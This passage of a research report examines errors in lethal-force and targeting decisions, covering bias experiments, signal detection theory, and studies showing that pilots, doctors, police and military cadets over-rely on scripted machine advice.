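|---|---|---|---|
| Americans, 2021 | 93 | 61% | 58% |
| Americans, 2020 | 101 | 49% | 56% |
| Americans, 2020, war between invented countries | 102 | 50% | 57% |
| Britons, 2022 | 43 | 37% | 52% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives the first figure as 67 percent.) The invented war made little difference, so Americans were probably not just siding with their own pilot.

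Danielson and colleagues treat 50 percent as the unbiased answer and conclude that people tend to assume guilt, but the four groups combined split almost evenly. Even that split is worrying, because someone who knows nothing about a person should start from the base rate, not 50 percent, and in most places where forces carry out strikes, fighters are a small minority. A man in a farmhouse with a known fighter is more suspicious than a passer-by, but the number of people who wanted to fire did not change when the researchers varied how close the bystander was to the fighter.

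People who wanted the pilot to fire estimated, on average, a 71 percent chance that the bystander was an enemy, compared with 46 percent among those who did not. Either the belief led to the choice or people adjusted the belief to justify it. To test this, the researchers told another 297 Americans the exact chance that the bystander was an enemy. Support for firing rose modestly with that chance, so the belief does affect the choice. At even odds, 40 percent wanted to fire, and 30 percent still did when the bystander was certainly a civilian. Only about 27 people were given each probability, so these figures are rough.

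Some of the remaining support for bombing comes from beliefs about what war permits. The researchers asked 579 Americans how far they agreed with ten statements of "total war", the view that an enemy's whole society is a legitimate target. One read "In war, everything and anything is fair game." People who agreed more were more willing to bomb, even when they accepted that the bystander was innocent and did not deserve to die, so their willingness did not come from mistaking a civilian for a fighter. The bystander's nationality, Iraqi or Swedish, made no difference, though the researchers had expected these participants to care less about the Iraqi.

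In the British sample, however, participants who supported total war more strongly were also more likely to believe that the stranger was an enemy. Britons supported total war less than Americans did, and only 32.5 percent of them wanted to bomb the stranger, not significantly more than wanted to bomb the identified civilians. Danielson and colleagues suggest that the difference in attitudes explains the difference in willingness to bomb, but their evidence is correlational, and the two countries differ in many other ways. Their data also show some sign that Americans with ties to the military were more willing to fire on the stranger.

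### Sensitivity and the response threshold

One viewer may make a mistake because they can't tell a rifle from a spade, while another who can tell them apart as well as anyone makes the same mistake by acting on weaker evidence. Psychologists measure these two causes separately with signal detection theory, a branch of statistics.

Suppose each figure on a screen gives the viewer an impression of threat that we can place on a scale. Unarmed people average 0 and armed people average 2. Both groups vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1, so they overlap. The distance between the averages, here 2, is the viewer's *sensitivity*, or d′. The viewer judges a figure to be armed whenever the impression exceeds a certain point, called the *response threshold*.

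With the threshold at 1, halfway between the averages, the viewer identifies 84 of every 100 armed people as armed and mistakes 16 of every 100 unarmed people for armed. If the threshold drops to 0.5, hits rise to 93 and false alarms to 31. Sensitivity is still 2, because the viewer's eyesight and the camera have not changed. A better camera that raised sensitivity to 3 would allow the same 93 hits with only 7 false alarms.

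The harm from a low threshold depends on the share of people who are armed. In a crowd of 1,000 people with ten armed fighters, lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.5 finds about one more fighter and marks about 150 more unarmed people as fighters.

A low threshold can still be reasonable if threats are common or missing one would be disastrous. It is harder to defend when it applies only to certain kinds of people who are no more likely than others to be armed.

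### The shooting game

Correll, Park and colleagues (2002), in *The Police Officer's Dilemma*, built a simple video game to look for such a difference. The player sees photographs of streets, parks and stations until a man appears in one, holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a phone, wallet, camera or can. The player presses one button to shoot and another to hold fire. Half of the men are Black and half are White, and half of each group are armed, so race does not predict who is armed.

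Players earned 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for sparing an unarmed one. They lost 20 for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for failing to shoot an armed one. Under these rules, shooting gives the higher expected score whenever the chance of a gun is above one in three. The researchers chose the penalties to weakly imitate the position of an officer who might be killed, so the game encourages a low threshold for everyone.

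In one version, 39 American students had 630 milliseconds to answer. They made these errors for every 20 men of each kind:

| | White men | Black men |
|---|---|---|
| Armed, but not shot | 2.46 | 1.48 |
| Unarmed, but shot | 2.40 | 3.29 |

The students made almost the same number of errors with both groups, but the kinds of errors differed. Their sensitivity was 2.47 for White men and 2.48 for Black men, so they could tell a gun from a wallet about equally well for both. Their threshold for shooting was 0.03 for White men and −0.24 for Black men, on a scale where zero is the midpoint and negative numbers mean a readiness to shoot.

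These figures leave out six confusing pictures, including one of a man whose striped shorts could be mistaken for a gun. When they are included, the difference for unarmed men is no longer statistically significant, although the overall pattern remains. When players had 850 milliseconds to respond, they made few errors, and the bias appeared mostly in their speed. They shot armed Black men about 10 milliseconds sooner than armed White men, and took about 11 milliseconds longer to decide not to shoot unarmed Black men than unarmed White men.

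The players did not need to dislike Black people to show the bias. Knowing the stereotype that links Black people with violence seems to be enough. In a third experiment, the bias was larger among students who thought other Americans saw Black people as violent, but it was not related to the students' own prejudice. In a fourth, with adults from the community, Black and White players showed about the same amount of bias.

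It is less certain that the stereotype works by lowering the threshold for shooting. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* models players as gathering evidence until they have enough to decide, with race affecting how that evidence builds up. If every Black man looks slightly more threatening to them, armed or not, they make the same errors as they would with a lower threshold. They would then shoot more unarmed Black men even if they applied one standard to everyone.

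### Turbans, posture and sex

Unkelbach, Forgas and Denson (2008), in *The turban effect*, adapted the game to test the effect of Muslim headgear. They took photographs of 16 men and women and added a white turban or hijab to a copy of each, so players saw the same faces with and without it. The figures appeared on the balconies of an apartment building holding a gun, a mug or a bottle. The players were students in Sydney, and the researchers analysed answers from 59 of them.

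The players were more inclined to shoot people in headgear. Unkelbach and colleagues measured this with a ratio in which 1 means no bias and lower numbers mean a bias toward shooting. It was 0.872 with headgear and 0.935 without. Players were also slightly worse at telling armed from unarmed people when the people wore headgear (a sensitivity of 1.73 against 1.82), so the difference was not only in their threshold for shooting. By a rough conversion, the effect was small and consisted almost entirely of extra false alarms, with players shooting about 22 percent of unarmed people in headgear and 19 percent of those without it, but nearly the same share of armed people in both groups.

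Players were readier to shoot at men than at women, as one would expect from how the label "military-aged male" has been used in practice. The experimenters also put some players in a good mood beforehand and insulted others. The angry players were slightly readier to shoot everyone, while the happy players were readier to shoot only when the target wore headgear. This suggests that a good mood in an operations room would not protect against stereotypes, but a group of 19 happy undergraduates is weak evidence.

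Biggs, Pettijohn and Gardony found in *When the response does not match the threat* that posture and the presence of a weapon both affected how threatening participants rated a person, and that these ratings strongly predicted whether participants would shoot. In a live exercise described in *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing upon an unarmed person*, 24 participants faced role players before receiving training. All 24 fired at the armed attacker, six fired at an aggressive unarmed person, and two fired at a passive unarmed person.

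### Do the biases hold up?

Results vary for race and ethnicity. Sadler, Correll and colleagues, in *The World Is Not Black and White*, found a bias against Black men in the response times of both students and police officers. But James, James and Vila (2016), in *The Reverse Racism Effect*, tested police in realistic simulators like those used for police training and reported the opposite bias. In *Pulling away from the trigger* (2024), participants shot armed Black men more often than armed White men but treated unarmed men of both races alike. *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups* (2026) compared police and civilians and found a bias involving Arab men, which came from faster and more accurate responses when those men were armed.

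The evidence that stereotypes lead people to shoot the unarmed is weaker than the evidence for the bias in general. In several experiments, players were quicker or more accurate when an armed man fit the stereotype. Fewer experiments reliably showed that players shot unarmed men more often when the men fit it, and Correll's own result depended on which pictures he and his colleagues counted.

Training explains some of the variation. Danielson and colleagues cite research in which trained police were less racially biased than civilians. Yet *Perception over personality in lethal force*, which compared combat-trained infantry, recruits and civilians, found that military training affected neither how threatening people seemed nor whether participants shot. Some training may teach people to ignore race without helping them interpret ambiguous movements.

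### How common threats are, and what the viewer has heard

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, participants searched for a target that was present in either half or a tenth of the displays. They found 58 percent of the common targets but only 40 percent of the rare ones. They also raised fewer false alarms when targets were rare, on 0.4 percent of the empty displays compared with 2 percent.

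The second effect is the one that matters for civilians, but the evidence for it is weaker. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* confirmed that people miss rare targets but found no change in false alarms, perhaps because there were few to begin with. These experiments used ordinary on-screen searches and did not test soldiers or police. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026) describes a likely mechanism, in which a person who expects many targets is closer to deciding "target" before looking. It also notes that expectations from experience can affect a search differently from expectations based on instructions. A soldier who has met ten ambushes this month may therefore behave differently from one whose commander has told him to expect ten.

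False alarms can be frequent even when no one should be shot. In the simulations described in *Heart rate of fire* (2024), participants fired on a non-hostile person in 21 percent of the scenarios that called for no shooting, and in 20 percent of those that also included someone they should shoot.

Prior warnings have a clearer effect. Taylor (2020), in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, put 306 serving officers through a firearms simulator and randomly varied what a dispatcher told them before the encounter. The officers came from 18 agencies, according to Inlander's *Study*, a news report on the experiment, and those who received wrong information were significantly more likely to shoot in error. Because of the random assignment, differences between the officers or the neighbourhoods they patrol can't explain the result.

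Soldiers also lean toward shooting when they can't see clearly, although the law presumes in cases of doubt that a person is not a target. *Movement Sensing Opportunities for Monitoring Dynamic Cognitive States* describes an experiment in which 83 US Army soldiers learned to distinguish a friendly camouflage pattern from an enemy one until they were right 80 percent of the time, then faced simulated figures wearing the patterns. *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty* (2024), from the same project, reports that when the patterns were less clear, soldiers were worse at telling friend from foe and readier to fire. As a result, they hit more enemies but also shot more friends.

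Under the threat of an electric shock, the soldiers answered sooner and with less confidence, but they were no worse at telling the patterns apart. Time pressure seems to have a similar effect. *How speed impacts threat assessment in lethal force decisions* (2023) found that people in a hurry decided on less evidence, although they took it in at the same rate. Participants judged threats confidently after seeing a picture for 30 milliseconds, less time than a blink.

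### From the screen to the strike cell

The staff who decide on a strike usually have minutes or hours, so their error rates can't be inferred from those of students who had 630 milliseconds. The effect of a warning is more likely to apply to them too. Wrong information led Taylor's officers, who were professionals, to make the same kind of error that the tip about a white Corolla caused in Kabul. Eight hours of watching did not correct that tip, and time to prepare can even do harm. In the live-fire exercises described in *Not according to plan*, shooters with more opportunity to plan hit more forbidden targets, though these were not errors of identification.

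Danielson's farmhouse scenario resembles a real strike more than the shooting game does, because the pilot is far from the danger, nobody has to answer in under a second, and the crucial fact about the second person is missing. But each participant read only one story and bore no responsibility for the answer. They could not ask for another drone pass or wait until the stranger came outside.

The experiments mostly test one person at a time. A shooting game can't reproduce what happened in Uruzgan, where reports of children had to pass through several people before they could reach the team on the ground. The mix of people is also different, since half of the men in Correll's game are armed, whereas a drone's camera over a town may show hundreds of civilians for each fighter.

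The decision in the game is also easier than the one in war, because a man in the game is a threat if he has a gun. In war, a viewer may correctly see a gun but misjudge whether its owner is an enemy, as with the aid convoy in Gaza. Police can often at least look at a suspect's hands, while a drone crew may have no clear view of them. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* (2026), a review of eye-tracking research, reports that accurate decisions were associated with looking at the right place, and that in one experiment elite officers increased their attention to the object in the hand from 18 to 71 percent as the encounter went on.

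Newer military tests are closer to real fighting, but only at close range. In *A virtual reality test to evaluate dismounted soldiers’ cognitive and psychomotor performance* (Koedijk, Landman and colleagues, 2026), 32 Dutch special-forces operators and support specialists could walk through rooms and speak to the people they met. Someone watching a compound from above, by contrast, can't call out to the people there and see who answers.

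Players of Correll's game learned after every shot whether they had been right, which strike teams rarely do. But people can learn the wrong lesson even from prompt feedback if the examples are unrepresentative. *How unintentional cues can bias threat assessments* (2021) found that bullet holes and scoring rings on practice targets can reveal which ones are hostile, so trainees may learn to shoot at targets with those marks. Analysts who train mostly on recordings of real attacks could similarly learn that a car stopping at a gate means a bomb, because nobody keeps recordings of all the cars that stop at gates and leave without incident.

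## What have aviation, medicine and policing shown about reliance on machines?

The people in the shooting games relied only on what they saw and what they had been told beforehand. In the 1990s, as airliners gained more computers that monitored their systems and advised the crew, aviation researchers began to study what happens when people also get advice from a machine.

### The flight simulator experiments

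Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known of these experiments in 1999. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight trials of about eight minutes on a desktop simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention, while also watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point.

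Half of the students also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid was right about 88 of the 100 events. It failed to announce six, and for another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted.

Students with the automated aid missed an average of 41 percent of the events it did not report, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65 percent of the time, and only one student never did.

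The aid still improved their scores overall:

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid got right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid made five fewer errors per hundred events, but more than half of their errors came from the twelve events in which the aid failed. If they had kept responding in the same way, the aid would have stopped reducing errors once it failed in about a fifth of events. That calculation weights every error equally, which is reasonable for button presses. In a strike cell, where some errors spare a fighter and others kill a family, a system could reduce the number of errors and still do more harm.

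Professional pilots also followed wrong advice. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway. Yet the pilots wrote afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

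*Automation bias*, a study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues of pilots who flew with computerised displays, found that pilots explaining their decisions were likely to recall expected cues that had been absent. This is a problem for anyone who investigates a strike by asking the crew what they saw, because a crew member may sincerely but wrongly believe that he checked the machine's answer against the video.

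### Why people stop checking

The simplest explanation is that checking takes effort and usually changes nothing. Psychologists describe people as "cognitive misers", who put no more thought into a problem than it seems to need. If a machine has already provided an answer, accepting it takes the least effort.

Attention is also limited, and people who trust a machine to watch something tend to look elsewhere. Researchers call this automation complacency, but disagree about whether it is the same thing as automation bias. According to Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey treated the two as overlapping results of the same processes of attention and decision-making. In Skitka's experiment, the joystick task competed with the gauges for attention. But competing tasks can't fully explain automation bias, since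 Lyell and Coiera found in a 2017 review that it also occurs when people have only one task.

Skitka distinguishes between people who follow a machine's wrong advice because they never look at the gauge and people who look at it but give it less weight than the advice. Displaying the gauge next to the advice could help the first group, but it is less likely to help the second, who have already seen the gauge.

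People may also believe that the machine is better at the job than they are. In Skitka's experiment, the more strongly students believed that following the aid made them more accurate, the more commission errors they made (a correlation of 0.59). Yet on average they underestimated the aid's reliability, thinking it gave correct instructions 82 percent of the time when the true figure was 94 percent. They also knew that the gauges were always right. People can therefore follow bad advice from a machine whose reliability they doubt, so telling analysts that their software makes mistakes may not change how they use it.

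People also tend to work less hard when they share responsibility with a group, and Skitka thinks they may treat the computer as another member. Commission errors correlated most strongly (0.66) with the feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map. But students reported this feeling after the experiment, so some may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves.

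If people make less effort when they share a task with a machine, adding a human teammate might not help much either. Skitka tested this with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Both members of a pair were responsible for watching the gauges and map, but the pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the students who worked alone. The second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to do, so the experiment resembles fairly well an operations room where the person assigned to check the work has other duties.

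The last explanation is the difficulty of checking. Lyell and Coiera concluded that the harder it is to check whether a machine is right, the more likely people are to trust it when they shouldn't. In the simulator, students only had to glance at another part of the screen to check, yet they followed most of the wrong instructions. To check a proposed target, an analyst may have to find a translator or ask for a drone that another unit is using.

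Even people who check a machine's output may trust it over conflicting evidence. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in the patient-safety press, describes a case in which a pharmacy worker using ordering software accepted diltiazem, a heart drug, instead of Dilantin, an epilepsy drug with a similar name. A nurse later noticed that the drug cabinet's display did not match a handwritten entry in the patient's medication record, but she trusted the display. She may have taken it for an independent source, although it was repeating the pharmacy's mistake.

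### Why a better machine can make checking worse

The more reliable a machine is, the less likely its users are to notice when it fails. This follows from how people decide what to check.

Suppose it takes three minutes to check a machine's answer properly. If the machine is right 90 percent of the time, a reviewer who checks every answer finds a mistake about every half hour. At 99 percent, finding one takes about five hours, and at 99.9 percent, about fifty. Few people keep looking carefully for something they almost never find. Those who do will still miss more mistakes than they would if mistakes were common, just as people miss more targets in visual searches when targets are rare. Users also learn from a machine's failures, and Romeo and Conti note that these, especially the first, can greatly reduce trust. Users of a very accurate machine rarely get that lesson, and perhaps only after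 years of success.

Here is what this could do to an office that handles 10,000 cases, with invented numbers:

| Share the machine gets right | Machine's mistakes | Share of mistakes the reviewers miss | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| 95% | 500 | 60% | 300 |
| 99% | 100 | 95% | 95 |

The number of mistakes that get through is the number the machine makes multiplied by the share that reviewers miss. When accuracy rises from 90 to 95 percent, the machine makes half as many mistakes, but the share reviewers miss triples, so 50 percent more mistakes get through. At 99 percent, the office makes fewer errors than before, but human review adds little because reviewers catch only five of the machine's hundred mistakes.

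How quickly vigilance falls in real offices surely varies and has to be measured. Romeo and Conti, citing Lyell and Coiera, report that higher accuracy can strengthen trust and make automation bias more likely. This supports the direction of the effect but not the numbers in the table. If reviewers kept checking as carefully as before, a better machine would mean fewer errors.

Checking less can also be reasonable. When mistakes become ten times rarer, each check prevents a tenth as much harm but takes just as long. A shop that uses software to sort customer complaints should probably stop checking most of them. But when one mistake can kill a dozen people, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing it justifies three minutes of an analyst's time.

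To estimate how many errors will get through, an army therefore has to test its software and reviewers together, at the error rate the reviewers will face in use. It can't test the software alone and assume that reviewers will catch a fixed share of its errors.

### Doctors and faulty advice

Medicine has better evidence than most fields about what happens when the machine is wrong, because researchers can give doctors deliberately bad advice on cases with known answers. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed studies of decision-support software, focusing on healthcare. Most showed that the software improved performance overall, but the reviewers thought people often failed to recognise the new errors it could introduce.

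PSQH cites two estimates from Goddard and colleagues' reviews. Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent, and clinicians dropped a correct decision in favour of wrong advice in 6 to 11 percent of cases. The first figure is a relative increase, so doctors who would get 20 of 100 cases wrong on their own would get about 25 wrong with wrong advice. Both effects look small next to the 65 percent in Skitka's simulator. One likely reason is that clinicians who have already reached a decision can compare it with the machine's advice, whereas Skitka's students were busy with a joystick and often had no opinion of their own before they saw the aid's advice.

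Radiologists who saw the machine's answer along with the image did much worse. In an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using a standard scale. A suggestion accompanied each image, and the radiologists believed that it came from a new AI system. In fact, the researchers had made up the system. They made the first ten suggestions correct so that the radiologists would trust it, and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, gives the results:

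| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the advice was good, and experience made a difference only when it was bad. A hospital that tested its staff with a system giving good advice would conclude that a beginner with software was as good as a veteran, and would discover the difference only when the software failed.

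The fall from about 80 percent to 20 percent overstates the harm of bad advice, because the comparison is with good advice rather than no advice. Some of the 80 percent may be images that the radiologists would have misread without the system's correct suggestion. The radiologists also knew they were in an experiment, where a wrong rating would not leave a patient with untreated cancer. Still, the system was wrong in 30 percent of the later cases, and even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of those images correctly.

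Large language models can give reasons for a wrong answer in fluent, confident prose. *Augmentation or erosion* describes it as plausible that this makes automation bias worse, but reports that none of the studies it identified tested the idea directly.

Doctors in a recent randomised trial had received training in AI. They diagnosed six cases and could choose whether to consult suggestions from ChatGPT. One group's suggestions were free of errors, while the researchers inserted errors into three of the other group's six. According to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9 percent in the first group and 73.3 percent in the second. The newsletter gives the gap as 14 points, but these averages differ by less than 12. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the faulty advice lowered accuracy by about 23 points on the other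 three.

The doctors in the trial had been trained and were free to ignore the advice, but these safeguards were not enough to prevent automation bias. AI-Rx concludes from this that the bias is a problem of neurobiology and not of education. The trial doesn't support that conclusion, because it didn't examine the doctors' brains and had no untrained group to show how much worse doctors would have done without training. A commander relies on the same two safeguards when he points out that his officers are trained and may reject any target the software proposes.

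### Arrests after a face match

Facial recognition in policing is closer to military targeting than automation in aviation or medicine is, because the machine's task is to identify a person. Police submit an image of an unknown suspect, and the software searches a database for the most similar faces. It can return similar faces even if the suspect isn't in the database.

In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop in 2018. Software had compared a still from the shop's security video with other photographs and returned one from his old driving licence as a possible match. The result carried a warning that it was only a lead and did not justify an arrest. A detective put Williams's picture in a photo line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft. She picked Williams, and he spent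 about 30 hours in custody.

Three years later, the same police force arrested Porcha Woodruff for robbery and carjacking after facial recognition software matched her face and the victim picked her from a photo line-up. She was eight months pregnant, but according to her lawsuit, the woman in the security video was not visibly pregnant. Prosecutors dropped both cases.

In each case a person checked the machine's answer, but the check was not independent. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video. Someone who then compares the same two faces is likely to see the same resemblance, whether or not Williams is the thief. Other kinds of evidence would have been much more useful, such as where Williams was on the day of the theft. In the carjacking case, it would have helped to ask whether a woman about to give birth could have committed the crime. A person who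 reviews military targets using the same traits as the software is not making an independent check either.

A large face database will almost certainly contain innocent people who look like the suspect. If the software wrongly matches a suspect with one innocent person in 100,000, a search of a million faces will return about ten innocent people. Most of the names will then be wrong even if the culprit is among them, as with the list of suspected fighters in the invented town.

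Some of this is poor police work. One way to tell whether automation bias contributed is to imagine that the lead had come from a person. If an anonymous caller had said that the man in the video looked a bit like Robert Williams, it is hard to believe that a detective would have arrested Williams after only a line-up. But nobody knows how often face searches lead to wrongful arrests. The public cases involve people who could prove their innocence and had lawyers, and there is no full record of the searches that led to correct arrests or to nothing.

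### Who resists bad advice, and when

Experience gives some protection. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as beginners, though they still gave the wrong rating more often than not. But professional pilots, despite their experience, shut down an engine that was not on fire. The protection may depend on what the experience is in. A radiologist who has read thousands of mammograms can judge an image without help, while someone who has used a reliable machine for years may mainly have learned to trust it. Reliance can also weaken the skill needed to check the machine. Neither of two sources tests this directly, but Aviation Today suggests that pilots who regularly fly by hand probably monitor the computer better the rest of the time, and *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* warns of a similar loss of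 skill among clinicians who accept recommendations uncritically.

The evidence on workload is mixed. According to Romeo and Conti, Goddard and colleagues found that complex tasks, heavy workloads and time pressure all increase reliance on machines, and Lyell and Coiera thought mental overload was the main reason people failed to check. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea with prescribing software. Participants made both kinds of error when the software was wrong, but neither more complex prescriptions nor interruptions made a difference. A later analysis of the same experiment also did not show that mental overload was the cause. Perhaps the tasks were not demanding enough, or perhaps people often don't check even when they have time. If the second explanation is right, giving Christo's analyst thirty minutes instead of three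 would help less than it seems.

Holding people accountable has also had mixed results. Mosier and colleagues tried to make some pilots feel more accountable, but this had no significant effect on performance. Regardless of group, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. This doesn't show that feeling accountable causes people to check more, because careful people may be more likely to do both. The failed attempt to increase accountability suggests that a commander can't make an officer feel accountable just by telling her that her name will be on the approval.

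Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies from 2015 to 2025, with 19,774 participants in total, and concluded that a machine's explanations may make it more acceptable to its users but often don't make their decisions more accurate. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. A list of reasons beside a proposed target might reassure an analyst without giving him a way to check whether they are true.

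Researchers found that people who put more effort into verification were less complacent about wrong advice. This is compatible with Lyell and Coiera's finding that automation bias increases when verification is harder, because the effort a check demands is different from the effort a person puts in. The best arrangement would make the evidence easy to reach and still require the person to examine it.

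Prior beliefs also affect how people use a machine's advice, as the ICRC warned. Romeo and Conti cite work by Lu and Yin suggesting that people who are confident in their own judgment, and know little about how the AI works, may judge it by whether it agrees with them. They may then rely too much on a system that agrees and too little on one that might correct them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by international experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats automation bias as a threat to human autonomy. It concludes from early evidence that relying on AI tools can encourage people to accept outputs without enough scrutiny and can weaken their critical thinking. The evidence is early for AI systems that write and reason in ordinary language, but it goes back three decades for machines that warn of engine fires or propose diagnoses.

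## Do people follow machine advice in military identification tasks?

People sometimes follow machine advice in these tasks, but how often varies greatly between experiments. Cadets at West Point followed an algorithm's wrong advice in about 4 percent of rounds, while online volunteers changed two-thirds of the answers that a robot contradicted. Only part of that gap comes from how the researchers counted. In all the identification experiments described below, the researchers scripted or simulated the machine's advice, so they knew when it was wrong.

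### Friendly or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment, an online survey of about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail.

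Participants practised on five pictures without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. In the ten test rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or completely hidden. A "team member" then told them whether it was friendly or hostile, and they could keep their answer or change it.

The researchers randomly varied three things about this team member: whether it was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through both, and whether its advice was right or wrong. This produced eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no advice and had no chance to change their answer.

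Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time when they received advice. The rate depended partly on their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimated that people at the bottom of the index changed their answer after an algorithm's advice 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those at the top. They liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this view, novices distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and well-informed people know when to check it.

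The evidence for the top of this curve is weak, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The curve also counts every change of answer, so correcting a mistake after good advice raises the rate as much as abandoning a right answer after bad advice. Knowledge of AI may have helped people tell good advice from bad. Among participants who had done badly during practice, the share of these changes that were corrections rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased.

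Many participants could barely do the task. On average, they identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, and guessing would have produced 2.5. A person who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so some of the changed answers were harmless. People who got every practice aircraft right changed their answer after an algorithm's advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right.

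When the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, participants changed their answer most often in response to the human analyst, but when the adviser was still in training, they did so more often in response to the algorithm.

### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer by eye, cadets followed the algorithm's wrong advice in 3.9 percent of rounds and civilians in 9.0 percent. A statistical model in the same paper gives higher estimates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

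The figures differ, apparently because they have different denominators. The lower rates are out of 516 rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the civilians, which is about how many easier rounds should have included an algorithm's advice. They therefore seem to include rounds in which the advice was right and could not mislead anyone. The model used only rounds with wrong advice. Since the advice was wrong about half the time, the model's estimates are about twice as high. They are also more useful to a commander who wants to know what will happen when the software fails.

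Even the model's figures understate how often people gave up a correct answer. There were only two possible answers, so wrong advice agreed with anyone whose first answer was wrong and could mislead only those who had started with the right one. The cadets identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly. If they did as well in the easier test rounds, they abandoned about 11 percent of the correct answers that the algorithm contradicted. The civilians' practice score of 52 percent was too close to guessing for a similar estimate to be useful. But if they had fewer correct answers to abandon than the cadets, the model's figures also understate the gap between the groups.

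Kahn and colleagues think military education and training in AI may explain the cadets' advantage, though they say they cannot prove it. But the groups differed in other ways. The cadets were mostly men, more of them had studied science or engineering, and they took the survey three years later, when chatbots had become common. The model still finds a gap after adjusting for sex, age, practice scores, and background and trust in AI. It can't adjust for effort, and a future officer may care more about telling enemy aircraft from friendly ones than someone answering an online survey does. The cadets' rate also rests on only 20 errors, and the model's uncertainty range for it is 4.4 to 12.1 percent.

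Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' knowledge of AI explains the difference, because it put them further along the curve from the earlier survey, toward the well-informed end, but this may not be the reason. The cadets averaged 0.41 on a slightly different version of the index, and the formula that Horowitz and Kahn fitted to their data peaks at about 0.42, so by that formula the cadets should have been among the people most easily swayed. The unadjusted averages peak at around 0.2, which fits the explanation better. In the 2026 model, however, neither background in AI nor practice scores predicted who followed wrong advice.

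The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser had undergone extensive testing, at 8.5 percent compared with 4.6 percent. The civilians made almost no distinction. (The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as these, without explaining why.) Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' preference for tested advisers as a sign that their trust was well calibrated. That preference would be sensible outside the experiment, where a tested system ought to be better than an untested one, but in the experiment both kinds of adviser were right about half the time, and the cadets had no way to find that out. An officer who trusts a targeting system because its maker says it has passed extensive tests is in much the same position.

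### Over-reliance and aversion need different denominators

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. But the 45 percent appears to include people who kept a correct first answer.

The cadets received an algorithm's advice in 516 easier rounds, and the advice should have been right in about 258 of them. The paper counts 229 cases of aversion, which would mean that the cadets rejected almost nine out of ten correct recommendations. It is much more likely that in most of these cases the algorithm agreed with a cadet's correct first answer, so the cadet had no reason to change it. If the cadets' first answers were right 77 percent of the time, this accounts for about 200 of the 229 cases. The remaining 30 or so would be real refusals, out of about 60 rounds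 in which the algorithm could have corrected a mistake. This estimate is rough because it relies on practice scores.

A round tests how much someone relies on the machine only when its advice contradicts their first answer:

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First answer is right** | Person and machine agree | Changing the answer is a commission error |
| **First answer is wrong** | Keeping the answer may be aversion | Person and machine agree |

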